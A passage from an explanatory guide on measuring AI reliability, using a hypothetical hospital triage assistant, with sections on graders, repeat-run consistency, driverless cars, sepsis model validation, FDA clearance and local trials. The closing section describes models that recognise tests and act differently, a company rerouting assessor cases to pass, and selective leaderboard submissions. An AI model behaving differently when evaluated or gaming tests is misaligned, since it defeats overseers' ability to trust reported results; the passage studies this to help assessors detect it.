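Establishing the 2 percent claim for patients over 90 alone would take 149 emergencies in that group. Since the group accounts for 12 in every 80 emergencies, the company would have to collect about 1,000 to get that many. Recruiting extra patients over 90 and then weighting the results by the group's real share is cheaper. If even that costs too much, the report should give the number of cases and the bound for the group, because readers can easily take "no misses in 12" as good news.

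If the assessor calculates a 95 percent bound for each of ten separate groups, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach 40 percent. Assessors usually deal with this by raising the confidence for each group to 99.5 percent, which keeps that chance at 5 percent or less but increases the number of emergencies needed per group from 149 to 263. Few companies could afford that for ten groups, so the hospitals' clinicians should choose the two or three that worry them most before the trial starts.

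### Graders who make mistakes

So far we have assumed that whoever scores the answers recognises every miss. Suppose instead that a language model grades the assistant's prose answers on a larger set of emergencies and marks 5 percent of the answers as misses. Physicians check a sample and find that the grader catches 90 percent of real misses (its sensitivity) and clears 97 percent of good answers (its specificity).

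The observed 5 percent is a mixture of real misses that the grader caught and good answers that it marked wrongly. The assessor can work back to the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives 0.02 / 0.87, or about 2.3 percent. The assistant misses about 23 of every 1,000 emergencies, and the grader catches 21 of those. The grader also marks about 29 of the 977 good answers as misses, so more than half of the apparent misses are grading errors.

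The correction is accurate only if the figures used in it are. If the grader's specificity is 96 percent, the true miss rate is 1.2 percent, and if it is 98 percent, the true rate is 3.4 percent. An error of one percentage point in specificity can therefore change whether the assistant meets the limit, and measuring specificity that precisely would take more than 1,000 good answers. It would be more practical for physicians to reread the 50 or so answers per 1,000 that the grader marked as misses. That would remove the false alarms but would not find the two real misses that the grader passed, so the physicians should also read a sample of the passed answers.

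People are imperfect graders too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on exams run by chatbots, cites research on a British clinical exam for doctors in which differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about 1 in 25 pass or fail results. If a panel had that error rate, it would be twice the miss rate the company is trying to establish.

### Right once and right every time

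A language model can give different answers to the same message, so two very different assistants could both score about 97 percent if each case runs once. The first always rates the same 97 percent of patients correctly and the remaining 3 percent wrongly. The second has a 3 percent chance of rating any patient wrongly on any run.

The two assistants differ when someone repeats the cases. Over ten runs, the first is right every time for 97 percent of patients, and the second for 74 percent (0.97 to the tenth power). The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps, if it has to get ten steps right and each has an independent 3 percent chance of failure.

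A hospital might reduce the second assistant's errors by running it three times on each case and taking the most urgent rating, though this would cause more false alarms. Repetition would not reduce the first assistant's errors, but they are easier to study because an engineer can reproduce them. An assessor can tell the two kinds of assistant apart by running each case several times, but should not count the repeated answers as extra patients.

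Google researchers measured this difference in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers put every question to 18 models six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would be right on one try, on four tries in a row, and on all 16 tries if it answered each question in a family four times.

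| Model | Right on one try | Right on four tries at the same question | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models averaged 85.8 percent on the strictest measure. GPT-6.2 Astra behaves much like the first assistant, because requiring four correct answers to the same question barely lowers its score. On any given question, it is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. If its errors had been scattered at random, its chance of 16 correct answers in a row would have been about 70 percent rather than 92.4 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is closer to the second assistant. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest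 measure came from questions a model failed on all six runs, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

The scores probably make the models look less reliable than they are on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it, and they chose the variants in a similar way. A single person answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, which is below the single-try scores of the best models. The strictest measure counts one error in 16 as failure for the whole family, which is appropriate for a triage assistant but harsh for a tool whose user can ask again.

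Kelly and colleagues handled several of the statistical problems well. They treated each family as a cluster when calculating uncertainty. Among the top 12 models, the correlation within families was between 0.09 and 0.20, so by the design effect formula, the 544 questions count as roughly 340 to 430 independent ones. Most models got at least one answer right in all 136 families, but the reported interval for that perfect score still runs down to 97.3 percent. (The interval is two-sided. A one-sided bound like the one for the triage trial would be 97.8 percent, so a reader comparing two reports should check which kind each one uses.)

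An audit of the language model that did the grading, carried out with a second model, found that about 3 percent of the answers marked wrong might be acceptable. The audit didn't cover answers marked right, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers the grader accepted. Accepting wrong answers would be the more important error for a triage test.

The setting that controls how long a model reasons before answering also had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right in 35.3 percent of families at low effort and 67.6 percent at its highest setting. A triage company that tested at high effort and then lowered the setting to save money would be selling a less reliable product than the one it tested.

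### How reliable AI agents are

Agents can fail in more ways than a model that answers one question, because they use tools and take actions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined 12 metrics to measure them:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same outcome when it repeats a task, by similar steps and at similar cost.
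- Robustness is how much accuracy it keeps when someone rephrases the request, a tool fails or a database returns its columns in a different order.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that a user knows when to check its work.
- Safety is how often it breaks a rule, such as one against deleting data, and how much harm results.

Each dimension differs from accuracy. For example, an agent that fails a task every time gets the highest score for consistent outcomes, while one that succeeds half the time gets zero. The hospitals would therefore also need the accuracy figure.

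Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved only slightly. That finding dates from February 2026, and newer results from Kelly and colleagues suggest that reliability can rise quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right in 49.7 percent of families, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so in 73.7 percent. These results come from single questions rather than tasks with tools, so they don't show that agents have improved as much.

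Rabanser and colleagues measure safety separately. They multiply the probability of a violation by its average severity, but leave the result out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. It adds two dimensions for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory: whether they can recover from an error and whether people can govern them. Princeton University researchers told NIST in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that their findings on agent reliability were directly relevant to its draft guidance on benchmarks.

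For the triage assistant, a count of misses gives a missed broken wrist the same weight as a missed heart attack if the panel classed both as emergencies. The assessor could report the deadliest conditions separately, but these are rare, so the bounds for them would be very wide.

### Failures too rare to test for

The number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the miss rate claimed. To show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 emergencies without a miss, which would take about 750,000 arriving patients. Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago, with far stricter targets.

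Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. Observing one failure would take over a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and a good estimate would require more than one failure.

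Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined a shortcut called reliability growth modelling, in which engineers fix each fault they find and extrapolate from the improvement so far. In one experimental program, removing the first six faults reduced the chance of failure per input to less than 0.1 percent. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the common faults early and rarely triggers the ones that remain.

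Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different method. They calculated that someone who has no prior knowledge of a program and watches it run without failure should give it a 50:50 chance of running for as long again before it fails. After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer can expect another 1,000 with only about 50% confidence, and has almost no grounds for expecting a million.

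A reliability target can be reasonable even if nobody can test whether a product meets it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a critical system with a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours still has about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

AI companies have an advantage over aircraft makers because their tests can run much faster than real life. A company could generate a million imaginary patients and quickly test its assistant on all of them. Butler and Finelli accepted that a system that runs slowly in use but can be tested quickly could reach very high reliability figures, but noted that someone must also determine whether each answer is correct. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, later agreed that cheap computing had made very large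 simulated tests feasible. They argued that doubts about the test equipment and the judge of correctness then limit how much reliability the results can support. If 1 in 200 of the imaginary patients has the wrong label, testing on a million of them can't establish a miss rate of 1 in 10,000.

### What driverless cars have recorded

For driverless cars, we can compare the theory with experience because Kalra and Paddock calculated the required mileage in advance. Their paper, *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the zero-failure formula from the triage trial to the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars had no higher death rate, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, the fleet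 would need about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety from fatal crashes before release. It could establish more about injuries, which are more common. A few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate matched that of human drivers, though no real fleet could expect to drive that far without one.

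Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 95 percent. Waymo had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. With three crashes over that distance, the upper bound on Waymo's crash rate is about 0.03 per million miles, roughly a seventh of the human rate.

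For deaths alone, the record is still just short of what Kalra and Paddock required. Even if none of those crashes had been fatal, the bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above their benchmark of 1.09. That benchmark is also a national average for all roads, while Waymo's comparison excludes freeways.

The data come from Waymo, but the crash reports are public and outsiders can repeat the calculation. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This reduction is smaller and based on fewer miles, but it is in the same direction.

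However, these figures are averages over the roads Waymo has driven and the software versions it has used. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after three of its cars drove into a construction closure. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes a Waymo spokesperson as saying that the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Waymo's cars had also entered construction zones earlier in the year, and the company's corrective measures hadn't prevented more incidents. Good results on city streets were weak evidence about freeway construction zones, because the comparison left freeways out. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so miles from earlier years may have been driven by a different product from the one on the road now.

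### Evidence beyond testing

Waymo says it bases the decision to release a new version on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, rather than on its crash record. It uses the crash data afterwards to check whether the argument was right. Safety cases draw on other kinds of evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini examined how much reliability several of these kinds can support.

One is the maker's track record. If a company's methods have produced ten successful products out of ten, and nothing else is known, their formula puts the chance that the next will succeed at 11/12, or 92 percent. That is encouraging for a triage assistant but far too low for an aircraft. The estimate also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. A team that has built ten hospital scheduling tools has shown little about its ability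 to build a triage assistant.

Expert judgement has a similar limit. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that assessors should treat confidence in dependability claims formally, since they can rarely be certain. If an experienced physician is 99 percent sure that the assistant misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 emergencies, but has no idea how many it misses if she is wrong, the assessor can't rule out that it would then miss all of them. The cautious estimate of the chance of a miss is therefore just over 1 percent, almost all of it due to her doubt.

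Stress testing gives strong evidence about a bridge, because a bridge that holds 100 tonnes will also hold 50. The same inference doesn't work for software, which fails on particular combinations of inputs. An assistant that handles a long, misspelled message full of irrelevant detail may still fail on a short, clear one.

Using two AI assistants improves reliability less than their average error rates suggest if both find the same cases hard. If each misses 2 percent of emergencies and their errors are independent, both will miss the same emergency only 0.04 percent of the time. But suppose each misses 0.5 percent of typical emergencies and 15.5 percent of unusual ones, which make up a tenth of the total. Each still misses 2 percent overall, but both will miss the same emergency about 0.24 percent of the time, six times as often, even if their errors are independent within each group. Littlewood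 and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. The versions together were more reliable than one alone, but much less reliable than they would have been if their failures were independent.

AI models from different companies show the same pattern. In one family of four questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, on 78 of 108 runs. The other three questions caused only 11 failures combined. A second assistant built on another company's model would therefore catch fewer errors than the hospital might hope. A nurse is a better second check because she can see the patient, but only if she forms her own view before reading the assistant's rating.

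The remaining option is to release the product in stages and gather experience where errors do least harm. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems could start with less stringent requirements, as long as people decide openly how much risk to accept and don't overstate the technical evidence to justify it. The hospitals could first hide the assistant's ratings from the nurses, then show them at one hospital, and then at the rest.

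The first hospital can use the bound from the trial to plan staffing. If it sees four emergencies a day, it will see about 120 in a month. The assistant would rate four or five of them too low if its error rate were 3.7 percent, the highest rate consistent with the trial's 80 emergencies, and eight or nine if the rate were nearer 7 percent, the bound that allows for clustering. The hospital should have enough nurses on duty to catch these errors.

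## Checking that results hold where the system is used

The first hospital's staffing plan relies on a miss rate from the company's trial, but the hospital may not resemble those in the trial. The upper confidence bound allows for chance and the correction for clustering allows for ordinary variation among similar hospitals, but neither allows for a hospital unlike any in the trial. Finding out how the assistant performs there requires external validation, which means testing a system on data from places, people or times that its developer did not use to build it.

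### What differs from one hospital to the next

The assistant in the earlier example missed 1 percent of typical emergencies and 15 percent of unusual ones. One emergency in ten was unusual, so it missed 2.4 percent overall. At a hospital with many older patients, one in five might be unusual, and the same assistant would miss 3.8 percent.

Equipment, record-keeping and staffing matter too. Patients may write less on a phone than on a keyboard. The assistant also reads the hospital's records, so if one hospital lists blood thinners under current medicines and another records them in scanned letters, the assistant may miss them at the second. Nurses on a crowded night shift may also have less time to question a rating than those who took part in a trial.

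Even if none of this affects the assistant's accuracy, the hospital may have a different share of true emergencies, known as the prevalence. Suppose the assistant flags 98 percent of emergencies (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90 percent of other patients unflagged (its specificity). Two hospitals each see 10,000 patients:

| | 4 percent are emergencies | 1 percent are emergencies |
|---|---|---|
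| Emergencies | 400 | 100 |
| Emergencies flagged | 392 | 98 |
| Other patients flagged | 960 | 990 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 71% | 91% |

The general formula is:

share of false alarms = (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) / [(1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) + sensitivity × prevalence]

The number of false alarms is nearly the same at both hospitals, but about two in seven alarms are real at the first and only one in 11 at the second. Nurses at the second hospital could reasonably start to ignore the alarms, and the assistant's 98 percent sensitivity would then do little to help their patients.

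### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known external validation of a hospital prediction tool examined a sepsis model from Epic Systems, whose records software 56 percent of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. The model calculates a risk score from each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals had installed it before *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7 percent) of these patients' 38,455 stays.

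The researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 cases (67 percent) and raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. Staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. Only 183 of the cases the model caught were patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

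Moving to a new hospital explains only part of the gap. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the US government's and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in, which can be correct but come too late to be useful warnings. Singh didn't consider Epic's analysis wrong, but he thought its definition had little clinical meaning.

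Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that the researchers had picked a low threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. Epic also pointed out that the model might have helped the 183 patients. The objection to the threshold is fair with regard to false alarms, since a higher one would reduce them, but it would also miss more cases. The choice of threshold can't explain the low AUC, because the AUC takes every threshold into account. Staff would also have received alerts in about 38 hospital stays for every patient the model might have helped.

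Later tests of the same model gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. In 2024 another Michigan team found that the model's accuracy was 87 percent over a whole hospital stay, 62 percent before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53 percent before anyone had ordered a blood culture. One of these researchers, Jenna Wiens, is quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* as saying she suspects the data contained signs that doctors thought patients might have sepsis.

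Epic answered that other organisations had used the model in practice and reported earlier antibiotics and 44 percent lower odds of death from sepsis. In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Siwicki reports that a study at the MetroHealth hospital system in Cleveland found that Epic's warnings led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. These results don't contradict the Michigan findings, because an alert that repeats what a doctor already suspects may still make the doctor act sooner. A hospital has to check separately whether a tool is accurate and whether using it helps patients.

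### The rebuilt sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, adopting an international definition of sepsis and letting hospitals adjust the model using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to Epic's own figures, and it beat the old version at every site. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

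The new model is better, but the right threshold still depends on the hospital. To catch 60 percent of cases, the University of Michigan had to set the threshold at 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more cases.

The simple calculation for the two triage hospitals also gives the wrong answer here. At MetroHealth, 20 percent of alerts were correct, compared with 13 percent at Michigan, even though sepsis was less common at MetroHealth. The lower prevalence alone would have made a larger share of MetroHealth's alerts false, but the model's specificity was 96 percent there and only 83 percent at Michigan. Sepsis was probably harder to distinguish at Michigan, because a specialist centre treats many people who are very ill for other reasons. A hospital therefore can't predict its false alarms by combining published accuracy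 figures with its own prevalence.

### What people achieved with a language model

External validation of the sepsis model tested software that reads records. The triage assistant depends on what a patient chooses to type, which is another reason good test results may not hold in use. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied this with 1,298 adults in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache, and agreed on the right action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that could explain each scenario.

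The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search. Each participant imagined being the patient, then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered or what the researchers checked | Included a relevant condition |
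|---|---|
| The model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| The model's messages to a participant | 66–73%, depending on the model |
| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

Participants without a language model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who used one. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2 percent of the time, about the same as people without them. Even the models' own score was poor on this question, which is the one that matters for triage.

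Communication between participants and models failed in both directions. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models listed an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones. Two people who described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words received different advice from the model. One was to seek emergency care, and the other was to lie down in a dark room.

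Cheaper tests without human participants would not have revealed the problem. Some models scored above 80 percent on exam questions about a condition while the people using them scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than real people, and their results poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult.

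The participants weren't ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully or, in a panic, less fully. The models are also old, since Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, and they expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks. But the models could already name a relevant condition 95 percent of the time, so a lack of medical knowledge was not the main obstacle. A newer model would help most by asking better questions and giving one clear recommendation.

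Doctors do much of the work of diagnosis when they take a patient's history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an older study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the history alone matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. The paper proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions before it gives advice.

Some newer products interview the patient. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that questions patients for about three and a half minutes and writes a report for the specialist. When reviewers compared a sample of these reports with the specialists' notes, the diagnoses agreed in 67 percent of cases and clearly disagreed in no more than 6 percent. In most of the rest, the specialist had written nothing to compare. *Artificial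 intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which a purpose-built symptom checker reduced patients' uncertainty and led them to more appropriate care.

These results are more encouraging than those of Bean and colleagues, but they come from products designed for the task, so they are weak evidence about general chatbots. Evidence about what patients actually do is also scarce. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review from September 2026, found that research on self-triage relied largely on what people said they intended to do.

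### Testing the assistant together with its users

For the triage company, the assessor therefore has to test the users and the assistant together. The claim about missed emergencies already covers patients' own words, which can include misleading reassurance. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues added remarks in which family or friends played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, the share of responses with a changed rating rose from 3 to 13 percent. Nearly all the changed ratings were still medically acceptable, but a test without such remarks would have missed the effect.

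The claim doesn't cover the nurse, who makes the final decision. A nurse with a good assistant may not do better than either would alone. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and in both cases did worse than the AI alone.

Suppose the assistant misses 20 of 1,000 emergencies. The nurses correct half of those misses, but they also wrongly overrule the assistant on 2 percent of the 980 it got right. Together they miss about 30 emergencies (10 uncorrected and about 20 wrongly overruled), or 3 percent, which is no better than the nurses did before the hospital bought the assistant. In a trial, the hospital should record three ratings for every patient: the assistant's, the nurse's before seeing the assistant's, and the nurse's final decision. With these, an assessor can tell whether to retrain the nurses or fix the software.

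### What US clearance of a medical device establishes

A regulator may not have checked all this before a device reaches a hospital. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, and nearly all those that use AI go through a procedure called 510(k). The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, but doesn't have to run a prospective test, which follows new patients. The older device may also have had little testing.

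In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices. Only three devices had a trial that mainly measured something patients would care about directly, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to function. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy.

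This count probably misses some evidence, because the researchers found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries. A broader search by Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), reported in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, produced a higher figure, with some kind of clinical performance study for 505 of 903 devices. A buyer can conclude that many devices have had some clinical testing, but very few have published evidence that they make patients healthier.

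AI-enabled medical devices with no reported clinical validation seem more likely to be recalled. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices had been recalled, 182 times in total, mostly for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through 510(k). Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, medical specialty and year of clearance.

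This doesn't prove that more testing would have prevented the recalls. Companies that test thoroughly may also build better products, and a widely sold device has more users to find its faults. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls, which may partly reflect how many units they sell.

Ren and colleagues found a similar but less certain pattern. The recall rate was 7.8 percent for devices without a clinical study and 2.6 percent for devices with one. After they adjusted for other differences, the gap shrank, and the results were also consistent with no difference. The most common problems they found among recalled devices concerned how people used them, which is another reason to test devices with their users.

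Even if the triage assistant had US clearance, the hospital should still test it locally. It should also check the FDA's summary for how many patients and sites the company's study included, whether the study was prospective, and whether anyone like the hospital's own nurses took part.

### A local check in four steps

A hospital can test the assistant in four steps, each costing more than the one before and providing information the earlier ones can't.

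| Step | What the hospital can learn | What it still won't know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective run on local records | Whether the assistant works with its data and past patients | How it handles what patients type | A few weeks of an analyst's time |
| Silent trial | How often it misses emergencies among current patients | How nurses respond to its ratings | Physicians' time to label cases |
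| Supervised pilot | How patients and nurses use it | Whether patients do better than before | A clinician to check every case |
| Randomised comparison | Whether using it causes better or worse results | Whether this will last | Thousands of patients and a research team |

In the retrospective run, the hospital gives the assistant old cases and compares its ratings with the physician panel's decisions. This puts no patient at risk, and several years of records may contain enough rare conditions to be informative. But the analyst must remove everything that staff added after the patient arrived. If a record mentions a blood test for a heart attack, the assistant can use it as a sign that the doctor suspected one, as the first sepsis model apparently did with similar clues. Old notes are also mostly in a nurse's words, so a good result only justifies continuing the evaluation.

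In a silent trial, the system rates new patients but staff don't see the ratings, so a hospital can measure its accuracy before doctors have to respond to alerts. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran one on Epic's second sepsis model during 198,494 visits to nine Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts and neighbouring areas. The AUC was between 0.85 and 0.94, depending on which of three accepted definitions of sepsis they used. For predictions up to eight hours ahead, it was 0.90 in emergency departments but 0.76 in intensive care. At one possible threshold, the model would have caught 82 percent of cases, and about one alert in nine would have been correct.

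A short silent trial can't reconfirm the 2 percent claim, but it can reveal a serious problem. Suppose the hospital sees four emergencies a day and collects 50 in about two weeks. If the assistant's miss rate there is 10 percent, the hospital has an 89 percent chance of seeing three or more misses. If the rate is 2 percent, the chance is 8 percent. Three or more misses would be a good reason to stop and investigate, but two or fewer would not rule out a rate of 4 or 5 percent.

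The hospital has to decide beforehand what to do if the hidden rating is "emergency" and the nurse's is not. A physician could review these disagreements immediately, which protects patients but makes the trial less silent. The hospital should also run the trial before staff come to rely on the product. Wong and colleagues couldn't silently test Epic's second model alongside the first because the hospitals already depended on both for patient care.

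The supervised pilot is the first step in which the assistant can affect care. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a pilot at one hospital in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is promising, but by the same formula as in the triage trial, with no stops in 98 conversations the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off than with ordinary care. Such a pilot is most useful for finding practical problems, such as patients who give up halfway or nurses who never open the screen.

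The hospital needs a randomised comparison to measure the effect on care. Tao and colleagues assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese medical centres to use their chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes after patients used the chatbot alone and 4.4 minutes without it, and both patients and doctors rated the experience better. Because the trial assigned patients at random, the chatbot very probably caused the difference. But the trial mainly measured time and satisfaction, and shorter consultations are an improvement only if doctors don't miss more.

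Missed emergencies are much harder to compare because they are rare. A trial would need about 3,800 emergencies in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 3 to 2 percent in the share missed. At four emergencies a day, one hospital would take more than five years, by which time the company would probably have replaced the assistant. Twenty hospitals would need just over three months. They would need somewhat longer if they assigned the assistant to whole shifts rather than individual patients, which might be necessary because nurses can't easily forget what they learned from it an hour earlier. A single hospital would do better to complete the first three steps itself and join others for the fourth.

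## Systems that behave differently when tested

All these trials rely on the assistant behaving the same way after an assessment as during it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, calls this the "silent assumption" behind safety benchmarks. It can fail if the company serves a different version from the one tested, if it tuned the product to the test, or if the model recognises a test and acts differently. None of these requires dishonesty, but the best-known example, from the car industry, was deliberate.

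### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen installed software in some of its diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, put the number of vehicles at nearly half a million.

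The testers had real cars, and their readings could be perfectly accurate. But the engines ran during the test in a way that drivers never experienced, so repeating the test would have produced the same good result. A larger sample would have tightened the confidence bound without fixing this problem. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that the agency told car makers it would add further tests designed to look for such software.

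An AI company could do the same thing more easily, because its product usually runs on computers it controls. If the triage company recognised the assessor's account, it could send those cases to a more expensive model or have a physician correct the answers. If the assistant missed 12 of 400 emergencies in a test that allows three misses, the physician would have to correct only nine answers for it to pass.

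More often, the versions probably differ because someone updated the product. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, mention a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice, so the researchers unknowingly studied two different systems.

### Picking the best of many versions

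A company can mislead buyers by testing many versions of a system and publishing only one result, even if it serves exactly the version that result describes. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which people put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena's organisers let a few companies enter several unpublished versions at once and reveal only the score they preferred. They counted 27 such versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4.

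Every score is partly luck, so the best of 27 scores will usually be too high. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The difference is within the margin of error, about 20 points either way for each score, but a company that could hide the lower score would have moved above those four models without improving its own. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them.

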